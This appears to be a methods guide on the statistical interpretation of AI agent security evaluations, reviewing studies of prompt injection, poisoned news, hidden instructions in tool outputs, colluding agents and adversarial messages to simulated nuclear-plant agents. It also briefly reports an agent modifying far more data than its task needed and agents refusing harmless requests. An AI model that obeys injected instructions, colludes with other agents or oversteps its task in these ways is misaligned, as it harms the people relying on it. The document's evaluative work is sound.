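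Attacks intended to make the system buy succeeded against the single assistant 70 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1 and 88 per cent with Qwen3. Against the four multi-agent layouts, they succeeded 29 to 48 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1 and 60 to 82 per cent with Qwen3. The gaps for GPT-4.1 are much larger than the variation between repetitions. The smallest gap for Qwen3 is under six points, and the researchers didn't rerun that model.

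The systems faced attacks on different days, because each was tested only on days when it would not have bought anyway. For Qwen3, that left 106 asset-days for one layout and only 45 for another. Rewriting one agent's objective also gives the attacker control of the whole system when there is a single assistant, but of only one of three analysts in a team. This is a real advantage of dividing the work, as long as the attacker can't reach the agent that decides. In a fuller version of the trading team, an attack on the risk manager, which made the final decision, succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time.

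*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues, 2025) tested a much simpler kind of team. Its "agents" are repeated samples from one model that answer the same maths question and then vote. They have no separate roles or tools and exchange no messages, so they aren't a multi-agent system in the sense used here. The researchers added stray punctuation or spelling mistakes to the questions and tested six open models on four question sets. Average accuracy rose from 66 per cent with one agent to 77 per cent with 25, and most of the gain came from the first five. But spelling mistakes taken from Wikipedia's edit history lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points however many agents voted.

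The sample of questions is large, with about 1,300 in one of the four sets, and the researchers collected 25 answers to each question. The averages should therefore be fairly precise for questions of these kinds. The attack success rate is harder to interpret. It is the share of correctly answered questions that the system gets wrong once they are corrupted, but some of those answers would have changed if the researchers had asked the clean question again. A model that gets a question right 80 per cent of the time will fail a second attempt 20 per cent of the time. To separate the effect of corruption from this chance variation, the researchers would have to compare two sets of answers to the clean questions.

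The abstract's claim that the robustness gap persists "regardless of the agent count" is also too broad. With five agents, light punctuation noise barely affected most models' accuracy. Attack success fell as agents were added on the easier question sets, but changed little on the hardest.

Voting removes mistakes that the agents make independently, but a misspelt word reaches all 25 agents, so many may misread it in the same way. In one of the trading layouts, three analysts vote and two votes decide. On 44.6 per cent of the days that counted, at least one uncompromised analyst already wanted to buy, so an attacker needed to corrupt only one more. Attacks with false news succeeded 44.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as expected. When the attacker corrupted two analysts, the rate rose to 68.7 per cent. The uncompromised analysts rarely wanted to sell, and false news meant to make the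 system sell succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) tests a method that learns which agents should communicate with each other. The researchers replaced one of three agents with a saboteur that gives wrong answers to general knowledge questions. Accuracy fell by 2.86 points with the new method, compared with 8.57 for a debate between agents and 10.00 for two other methods. The paper calls its method the most robust. A test would need at least 70 questions to produce all these percentages, and with 70 the drops would be two, six and seven answers. Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.17 for the difference between two and seven, if they are treated as simple counts out of 70.

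### Which layout is safest

The layout with the lowest failure rate depends on the attack. These are success rates from *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* for GPT-4.1, with the same three analysts either voting or reporting to one agent that decides:

| Attack | Analysts vote | One agent decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten objective, to make the system sell | 0.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten objective, to make it buy | 9.5% | 61.6% |
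| False news, to make it sell | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| False news, to make it buy | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| Hidden instruction, to make it buy | 51.2% | 33.2% |

Each rate is based on 250 to 304 asset-days, but these cover only five assets, often on consecutive days. If each asset is treated as one observation, as in the paired analysis of the purchasing data, voting has an advantage of 57 points in the top row, with a 95 per cent interval of 33 to 81. That result would probably hold for similar assets. For false news intended to make the system buy, voting does 21 points worse, but the interval of −7 to 49 includes zero. Attack success rates against the voting team in that row ranged from 8 per cent for bitcoin to 76 per cent for Nvidia shares. Both intervals may be too narrow, because all five assets were observed in the same three months and their prices often move together.

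After seeing the attack success rates, the researchers in the trading study devised a score for how much of an attack should survive in each of the four layouts. The score's correlation with the average success rate is 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen3. The paper describes such correlations as "a directional signal" because there are only four layouts. That description is appropriate, since the *p*-values with four points are 0.15 and 0.12. Across the 240 individual results, the rank correlation is only 0.18, and it is zero for attacks intended to make Qwen3 sell, so the direction itself may not hold for another model. The paper says only that dividing the work "may improve robustness" compared with using a single assistant.

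Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, compared layouts on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark has 300 attacks, with 50 of each of six types, split evenly across five fields such as finance and healthcare. They tested ten models in teams of four agents, using layouts from the AutoGen and CrewAI toolkits. Most of the reported rates are for a single attack type, so they rest on 50 attacks, apparently with one run each.

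In AutoGen, the researchers compared a team led by an orchestrator, which plans and assigns the work, with a team whose agents take turns in a fixed order. When attackers hid instructions in a tool's output, attacks succeeded 27 per cent of the time on average against the orchestrated team and 56 per cent against the fixed-order team. The orchestrated team had the lower rate with nine of the ten models and tied with the tenth. But when attackers put the instruction directly in the user's request, the result depended on the model. With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 78 per cent of the time against the orchestrated team and 92 per cent against the fixed-order team. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, they succeeded 94 per cent of the time against the orchestrated team and 40 per cent against the fixed-order team.

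Even the advantage against hidden instructions may be specific to AutoGen's orchestrator. With GPT-4o, these attacks succeeded 8 per cent of the time against AutoGen's version and 42 per cent against CrewAI's. Averages can also hide a pattern. CrewAI's centralised layout scored higher for safety than its decentralised one with six of the seven models tested, but Llama 3.1 went so strongly the other way that the two layouts' average scores are nearly equal (37 and 36 out of 100).

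The paper's 95 per cent intervals come from resampling the results for the five fields. When a rate is zero, the interval wrongly has no width, as it does with the usual formula. In 50 attempts, for example, GPT-4 in the orchestrated team never immediately refused a request from someone impersonating an authority. The interval for its immediate refusal rate is 0 to 0 per cent, although the true rate could be nearly 6 per cent. Resampling only five fields also tends to make the other intervals too narrow.

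The results also depend on how success is defined. When GPT-4o agents took turns, attacks by two colluding agents succeeded 6 per cent of the time if both had to carry out their part, but 48 per cent if one was enough. Kavathekar and colleagues acknowledge that their fields, attacks and layouts are not exhaustive. They also conclude that coordination between agents creates risks beyond those of single assistants. This is true of collusion by definition, since it needs at least two agents. But the study didn't test a single assistant, so it can't show whether a team is less safe overall.

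### The same defence with different models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied the model and the defences. Five agents run a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sends them messages for up to ten turns. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as cooling the core. The simulator determines this, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

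The main experiment compared GPT-5.4 mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 in eight settings, with 72 sessions per setting for each model. Attacks succeeded in 24 per cent of sessions against GPT and 38 per cent against Claude. In normal operation with all the other guardrails on, adding an extra agent as a safety adviser lowered GPT's failure rate from 20.8 to 1.4 per cent but raised Claude's from 33.3 to 43.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that the effect of a defence depends on the model.

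The adviser's effect in all four settings, calculated from the published rates, is less tidy:

| Setting | Change for GPT, in points | Change for Claude, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation, no guardrails | −8.3 | −4.9 |
| Normal operation, all guardrails | −19.4 | +9.8 |
| Coolant leak, no guardrails | +16.7 | −7.5 |
| Coolant leak, all guardrails | 0.0 | −11.1 |
| **Average** | **−2.8** | **−3.4** |

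During a coolant leak without guardrails, the pattern reverses, and the adviser appears to help Claude and harm GPT. On average, it lowers both models' failure rates by about three points. The data therefore support the claim that the adviser's effect depends on the circumstances, but not that it generally helps GPT and harms Claude.

The evidence on the guardrails is also limited. Switching them all on lowered GPT's average failure rate by 6.9 points and raised Claude's by 2.1. Even if every session were independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between these two effects would run from about −2 to 20 points. Lee and colleagues caution that the largest effect comes from one setting and one random seed, and should be confirmed with more.

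The paper's table lists the attacks on both models as identical, but according to the text, the attacker wrote new messages for each model. To remove this difference, the researchers replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models. Claude now had the lowest failure rate, 8.7 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent for GPT. This difference of four sessions doesn't show that Claude is safer, because a paired test gives a *p*-value above 0.5 whichever sessions each model failed. The replay also included no sessions from the setting in which GPT had failed only 1.4 per cent of the time, and the attacker had developed some of the recorded attacks against one model.

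Lee and colleagues emphasise that the four models failed in different sessions, describing their vulnerabilities as "nearly disjoint", and suggest that a panel of different models could protect a plant better than any single one. At least one model failed in 50 of the 149 sessions, and all four failed in none. But failures this rare would seldom coincide anyway. If each model failed independently at its observed rate, we would expect at least one to fail in about 55 sessions and all four to fail in none. Two or more failed in 13 sessions, slightly more than the nine or so we would expect by chance.

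Each model was also tested on each session only once. If Claude were tested on the same 149 sessions again, it might fail in a different set of them. Without repeat runs, we can't tell whether the models have different weaknesses or whether their failures just vary from run to run. The researchers didn't build the proposed panel, which would block any action that even one member rejects, and they call its perfect score an upper bound. The panel might also block a good deal of ordinary work.

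### Findings that recur

The designs differ most in how many distinct situations they cover and in whether they include a single assistant:

| Study | Distinct situations | Repetition | Single assistant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drammeh | 1 incident | 116 runs per system | Yes |
| *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* | 5 assets on 61 days | 31 conditions rerun three times on 50 asset-days | Yes, for attacks to make it buy |
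| Alavi and colleagues | 4 sets of maths questions | 25 answers per question | Yes |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | 300 attacks in 5 fields | Apparently none | No |
| Lee and colleagues | 36 groups of attacks in 8 settings | Two sessions per group in each setting | No |

In the trading, TAMAS and nuclear studies, a layout or defence that did well with one model or attack did badly with another. This finding is more credible than any single ranking because the studies' tasks and measures have little in common. It also needs less evidence, since a few clear reversals are enough to show that the best design isn't always the same. Some of the reversals are clear. For example, Gemini's results for two designs were 94 and 40 per cent, while GPT-4o's differed in the opposite direction.

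The trading and maths studies both found that combining several agents' outputs improves results, but protects less when the same corruption reaches most of the agents. Neither tested a team like the purchasing company's, in which a fixed rule sends each payment to a checker. If the planner and the checker both read a forged invoice, it may mislead both. The company could test this by running the same invoices twice, once with the checker seeing the invoice and once with it seeing only the supplier's records and the proposed payment, and comparing the failure rates.

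## Reporting a directional result and testing it properly

The 60 runs support a narrower claim than "the multi-agent system is safer", and the purchasing company's evaluators should make that claim hard to misread when they report to their managers. A manager who reads only the totals, 14 failures against 5, will probably draw the broader conclusion.

### What to report

A report on a small study should give these details, in roughly this order:

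1. The failures and runs for each system in each scenario, before any percentage.
2. Who wrote or selected the scenarios, and whether anyone revised them after seeing how a system behaved.
3. Every run left out of the totals, with the reason.
4. The exact version of each model, its tools and settings, and the dates of the runs.
5. An interval, and whether it covers only reruns of the same scenarios or other scenarios too.
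6. The population to which the claim applies.

The counts come first because they show where a difference comes from. In the purchasing data, scenarios 1 and 2 account for the whole difference. The dates matter because a developer may change a model it hosts, so test results from March may not apply to the agent the company uses in October.

Suppose the evaluators write: "Directional testing shows that our multi-agent system cuts security failures by 64 per cent, making it the safer choice for purchasing." The arithmetic is correct, since 5 is 64 per cent less than 14. But even if the company only reran the same five scenarios, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 85 per cent. The second half of the sentence is about all purchasing work, which the study didn't sample. The data support this version:

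> In five scenarios written by our staff, with six runs of each, the assistant broke company policy in 14 of 30 runs and the multi-agent system in 5 of 30. The difference is 30 percentage points (95 per cent interval 11 to 49 for reruns of these scenarios). The whole difference came from the two scenarios involving payments. Five scenarios are too few to show whether the multi-agent system would fail less often in other purchasing work (interval −22 to 82). We did not test either system on harmless tasks.

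This is longer and less exciting, but a manager can act on it. The evaluators would also give the model versions and dates, and state that they excluded no runs.

Adding the word "directional" doesn't fix the original sentence, because "64 per cent" still states a size and a directional result leaves the size of the difference open. People who repeat the figure will also probably drop the adjective. A ranking has a similar problem because it makes a directional claim about every pair of systems in it, so evidence too weak to show that one system beats another is also too weak to rank one above the other.

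Results that show no difference need the same care. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports experiments on coding agents and describes each null result as "no difference was detected", because none of the experiments was large enough to show that two agents were equal. For example, six versions of one agent solved between 37 and 44 of the same 70 tasks, and the paper doesn't rank them. In the purchasing study, each system failed 3 of 18 runs in the scenarios without payments. The observed difference is zero, but its interval extends about 25 percentage points either way, so the company can't conclude that the systems are equally safe in those scenarios.

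### How official joint tests word their limits

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the full results of the exercise in which agents passed at best 60 to 70 per cent of safety tests. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with a single run of each task. They warn that a sample of this size makes it hard to generalise, so they put patterns of behaviour ahead of exact figures. They also point out that a two-point difference in pass rate is only about three tasks, a conversion readers can apply to any comparison in the report.

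The pass rate measures more than safety. For some tasks, an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30 per cent of the benign tasks. Some of the gap between these agents and the chatbots in the earlier exercise may therefore come from the agents' trouble carrying out tasks. The report rightly calls its results directional, but a larger sample wouldn't show how much of the gap concerns safety.

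*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a later exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes tested whether three agents would leak sensitive information during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. They scored correctness and safety separately. If an agent never sent an email, they marked the leak check for that email "not applicable" rather than a pass, and they reported how often this happened.

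Each institute built its own software for the test and ran all 12 scenarios, ten times per model. Their tables print counts beside the percentages and list the runs that Singapore excluded because they hit a limit on the number of steps. This lets readers check how much the exclusions matter. For the six scenarios that Korea designed, these are the shares of runs that met every correctness criterion:

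| Model | Singapore, as reported | Singapore, counting excluded runs as failures | Korea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 of 56 (71%) | 40 of 60 (67%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| B | 41 of 55 (75%) | 41 of 60 (68%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| C | 34 of 52 (65%) | 34 of 60 (57%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

The two institutes' reported results for model C differ by 15 points. If we count the excluded runs as failures, which seems fair for an agent that didn't finish its work, the difference falls to 7 points. Reporting only the percentages would have made the two sets of results look less consistent than they are.

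The table also shows why the models shouldn't be ranked on correctness. Model B comes first in Singapore's results and model A in Korea's, but once we include the excluded runs, only one or two runs separate these two models in either set of results. On the share of individual correctness criteria met, the order is B, C, A in Singapore and A, B, C in Korea. There is stronger evidence that model B was safer than the other two on the six scenarios that Singapore designed. It was fully safe in 60 of 60 runs with Singapore's software and 59 of 60 with Korea's, while the others were fully safe in about half. However, if we treat each scenario as one observation, six clean scenarios are still compatible with a leak in more than a third of similar ones.

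Baek and colleagues give no intervals in their tables, and both reports anonymise the models. This helps keep a methods exercise from becoming a ranking, but it also prevents anyone from repeating the test or checking whether a newer version has improved.

### NIST's guidance

NIST's February 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), addresses the fifth and sixth items on the list. It asks evaluators to say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, and to disclose the assumptions behind their intervals. It also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than with simple averages.

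These statistical models also show differences that an average hides. A set of AI models scored about 83 per cent on each of two tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the tables task, their answers to the same question were more consistent when it was repeated, but their performance varied more from one question to another. Extra questions would therefore improve the precision of the score more on the tables task than on the logic task.

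The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and five scenarios are too few to check them. The purchasing company can still follow the advice to state what its interval covers, because that requires no modelling. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a broader set of draft practices that covers agents. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

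### From a pilot to a confirmatory study

A pilot is good at suggesting hypotheses. The purchasing study suggests that the multi-agent system is better at stopping fraudulent payments, perhaps because of its fixed rule. To test that, the company needs a confirmatory study, which it plans before collecting the data:

| Decision | The company's plan |
| --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | The multi-agent system fails less often than the assistant, averaged over scenarios |
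| Scenarios | New ones, based on a random sample of last year's emails and written by someone who hasn't seen the pilot's results |
| Failure | The same definition of a policy violation, scored by two people who don't know which system they are reading |
| Analysis | One paired comparison, with each scenario as one observation |
| Exclusions | Only runs in which the test software breaks, each replaced by a new run |
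| Stopping | After all planned scenarios, or immediately if an agent causes harm outside the test |

The scenarios have to be new because the hypothesis came from the old ones. The multi-agent system looked good partly because scenarios 1 and 2 happened to suit it, and it would probably look good on them again. For the same reason, the company shouldn't add the pilot's 60 runs to the new total.

In Nguyen's experiments, three changes to a small coding agent each improved on its original score in a first screening, by 1.0 to 6.2 percentage points. Nguyen then tested each change once on new tasks, using a rule for passing fixed in advance. The differences from the original were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and none passed. The third change had a one-sided *p*-value of 0.0405, but the rule required 0.025 or less. Without the rule, a researcher could have chosen a threshold of 0.05 and declared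 success. The third change may still be a real improvement.

The original agent's score also changed by 1.17 points when Nguyen reran it on the same 128 tasks with nothing changed. That difference is larger than the smallest screening gain.

A stopping rule prevents the extra false positives that come from checking results repeatedly. If two systems are equally safe and the evaluator checks the *p*-value at five equally spaced points, intending to stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop early can keep that chance at 5 per cent by setting a stricter threshold at every check, about 0.016 for five checks.

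### How large the confirmatory study should be

The size of the study should depend on the smallest difference that would change the company's decision. Suppose that the multi-agent system costs £40,000 a year more to run, and that the company expects 20 attacks a year, each costing £20,000 on average if it succeeds. The extra cost pays for itself if the failure rate falls by at least

40,000/(20 × 20,000) = 0.10,

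or ten percentage points. By the calculation in the comparison of the two systems, detecting a difference of ten points takes about 135 scenarios with six runs of each by both systems. At £500 per scenario and £5 per run, this would cost about £75,600.

A study designed to detect the 30-point difference found in the pilot would need only 15 scenarios and cost £8,400, but it would miss a true difference of ten points about 85 per cent of the time. If that happened, the company would have spent the money on another inconclusive result, which somebody might well misread as evidence that the systems are equally safe.

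Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, where detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs of the benchmark and a gain of one point takes about 36. These figures match the standard formula with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so they account only for variation between repeated runs of the same 500 tasks.

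If £75,600 is too much, the company can test a narrower claim, such as one about attacks that involve changed bank details. Those scenarios would probably vary less than a mixture of payments, web pages and customer requests, so the company would need fewer of them. The result would apply only to attacks of that kind.

### Spending a fixed budget

With about £19,000 to spend on the comparison, the company could divide the money in several ways. The standard errors here assume that the variances estimated from the pilot are correct:

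| Scenarios | Runs of each by each system | Standard error of the difference, for similar scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 330 | 16.0 points |
| 19 | 50 | 8.3 points |
| 32 | 10 | 6.9 points |
| 34 | 6 | 7.1 points |
| 37 | 1 | 10.4 points |

Spending the whole budget on the original five scenarios is by far the worst choice. The best is about ten runs of each scenario, though six is nearly as good. Running each scenario only once is a poor choice here because a scenario costs a hundred times as much as a run, so skipping repeats saves too little to pay for many more scenarios.

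Repeats are harder to justify when more questions already exist and are easy to add. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of using a fixed number of model calls on the MMLU benchmark. It found that asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then, when they ran out, varying the wording of the prompt. This is about what we would expect, since asking a third as many questions would multiply the error by √3, or about 1.7, if repeats added no information.

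Repeats are more useful if the evaluator concentrates them on tasks whose results vary. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, runs the 19 most reliable of its 42 tasks once and repeats the other 23, using a different layout of objects each time. The overall score from these 111 episodes varied less than the score from running every task three times, which took 126 episodes. Every task kept the same weight in the average, so the repeats didn't give the difficult ones more influence on the score. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also divides a fixed number of outputs between new tasks and selected repeats. On a programming benchmark, its method gave intervals that were typically 31 per cent narrower than those from uniform random sampling of the same 1,100 outputs. Random sampling alone would need about twice as many outputs to give intervals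 that narrow.

In some studies, run-to-run noise is the larger problem. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 combinations of settings and task five times each, and attributes about 54 per cent of the variance in scores to differences between repeated runs of the same combination. Someone choosing a configuration for those particular tasks would need more repeats.

### A pilot that did not survive review

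*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes a failed pilot and the studies that replaced it. The paper's agent looks for security weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable practice software and reports what it finds. Moutesidis wanted to know whether the agent's safeguards made its reports more accurate. In the pilot, he ran five versions of the agent three times each, one with all the safeguards and four with one removed.

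The first write-up called the main comparison "clean". Moutesidis then had a language model review the pilot with instructions to break the result, and the review rejected the headline statistics on four grounds:

- The scoring software used keywords chosen to fit the findings of those same 15 runs. In seven runs, it marked a finding as false that another part of the system had accepted as real.
- The scores depended on how much evidence the judge received. When Moutesidis corrected the packaging of the evidence, the version with all the safeguards moved from worst to best.
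- Every run with all the safeguards had scored above every run without one of them, the verifier. With three runs each, complete separation in one direction or the other happens by chance one time in ten. Five versions give ten pairs, so we would expect one such result even if no safeguard did anything.
- The prompt for one version told the model that it was part of a controlled experiment, which may have changed its behaviour.

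The review also corrected a safety count. The pilot had reported that the agent contacted a forbidden test machine in 0 of 15 runs, but that count included a run nobody had measured, so the right figure was 0 of 14. The correction barely changes the upper bound, but readers should know that the unmeasured run was the first one of the version with all the safeguards.

Moutesidis kept one hypothesis, which concerned the verifier, a second model that checks findings before they enter the report. The next study had ten runs with the verifier and ten without it, in a random order fixed beforehand. Each run started afresh, whereas the pilot had carried information from one run to the next. Moutesidis wrote down the measures, tests and exclusion rule before the first run, and afterwards published a log of six departures from the plan.

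With the verifier, the agent rejected a median of two findings per run before reporting, compared with none without it (*p* = 0.00003). That difference was almost guaranteed, because the verifier is the part of the system that rejects findings. The share of reported findings judged to be real is more informative. Its median was 47 per cent with the verifier and 35 per cent without it (*p* = 0.0087). A language model made those judgements, and people have not yet checked them as planned.

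A third study, with 40 runs, tested the verifier separately from the fixed rules that act on its verdicts. The study attributed the rejections to the verifier, while the rules by themselves rejected no false findings. The full system kept 76 of 81 real findings, or 94 per cent, but the lower bound was 87.5 per cent, short of the 90 per cent target Moutesidis had set in advance. Reporting the missed target makes the positive results more credible. The second study used one practice application and the third used two, so the results don't show how the verifier would perform on other software.

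### Twenty-six pilot runs with a different model

A larger study doesn't confirm a pilot's result if it tests something else. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, studied groups of five agents that had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader. In one task, the groups reviewed a software specification containing three planted errors. The pilot used Llama 3.3 70B in three rounds, and the share of groups that found at least one error fell from 8 of 9 to 5 of 8 and then 1 of 9.

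A fall from eight to one is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003). Something in the set-up or the scoring may have changed between rounds, but the account of the pilot doesn't identify it. Fukui attributes the fall to the multi-agent setting, although the reported pilot includes no runs of Llama working alone. The main study used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it didn't retest the fall.

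The main study has 365 runs. Besides the specification task, groups discussed a scenario in which a building's management system made increasingly coercive demands. Fukui scored these discussions with a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of private monologue and with protective language, and falls with sexual content. These are the main predictions and what happened to them:

| Prediction | Result |
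| --- | --- |
| A hidden coordinator raises the index more than a visible leader | Supported (*p* = 0.001) |
| A visible leader raises it more than having no leader | Not supported; the difference went the other way (*p* = 0.26) |
| The type of leadership and the ethical instructions interact | No interaction (*p* = 0.56), though leadership had an effect by itself |
| The same two factors affect how often groups find errors | Untestable, because every group found at least one |

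The first result is statistically solid for this model and scenario, but harder to interpret. The hidden coordinator was told that the other agents couldn't see its statements directly. An agent told this might well use its private channel more, which would raise the index without any "dissociation". The other agents also used their private channels more than agents under a visible leader did, so this instruction may not explain the whole effect.

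The error-finding scores can also count errors that aren't there. Fukui ran 60 groups on a specification with no planted errors, and all 60 triggered the scoring keywords. Groups discussed privacy whether or not the specification contained a planted privacy error, and that error accounted for nearly all of Llama's detections in the pilot.

Fukui registered the plan publicly after collecting the discussion data, while the specification runs were still under way. The analysis began after registration, which is better than no registration but offers less protection than a plan made before the data exist. The most striking result, that hidden coordinators used private monologue far more than their workers did, came from an unplanned analysis, and Fukui rightly says it needs replication.

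The paper nevertheless recommends that companies avoid hidden coordinators in safety-critical systems. It calls this a preliminary recommendation based on a single model. But redesigning a working system is expensive, and the study found no effect of hidden coordinators on the quality of the work.

### Acting before confirmation

Weak evidence can justify a response that takes little effort. In the second study by Moutesidis, the agent twice changed far more data than it needed to, once with the verifier and once without. Both incidents happened in disposable test software. Two incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but the same behaviour could do serious harm outside a test, and prohibiting it took only one sentence. Moutesidis added that sentence to both versions' instructions after the eleventh run. This disturbed the experiment slightly, since the remaining nine runs had different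 instructions. Moutesidis logged the new instruction and checked that the main result had the same direction before and after it was added.

The purchasing company is in a similar position with forged invoices. Confirming new bank details by telephone takes little effort, so the company can start tomorrow and stop if the calls turn out to be useless. It should set a date to review the practice, because precautions adopted after single incidents tend to accumulate.

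Replacing the assistant with the multi-agent system is a different decision. It would cost £40,000 a year and need a reduction of ten points to break even. The pilot showed a reduction of 30 points, but if payment attacks make up only 10 per cent of real attacks, the reduction shrinks to 7.5 points and the company would lose £10,000 a year. The company would break even if the share were about 13 per cent. It can estimate the real share by going through last year's attacks, which would cost much less than a confirmatory study and might be enough to make the decision.

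The telephone calls also weaken the case for replacing the assistant, because calls that catch most forged bank details would remove much of the multi-agent system's advantage. The company should compare the multi-agent system with the assistant plus the calls. It has no data yet on that comparison or on attacks that exploit messages between agents, which the new system would introduce.
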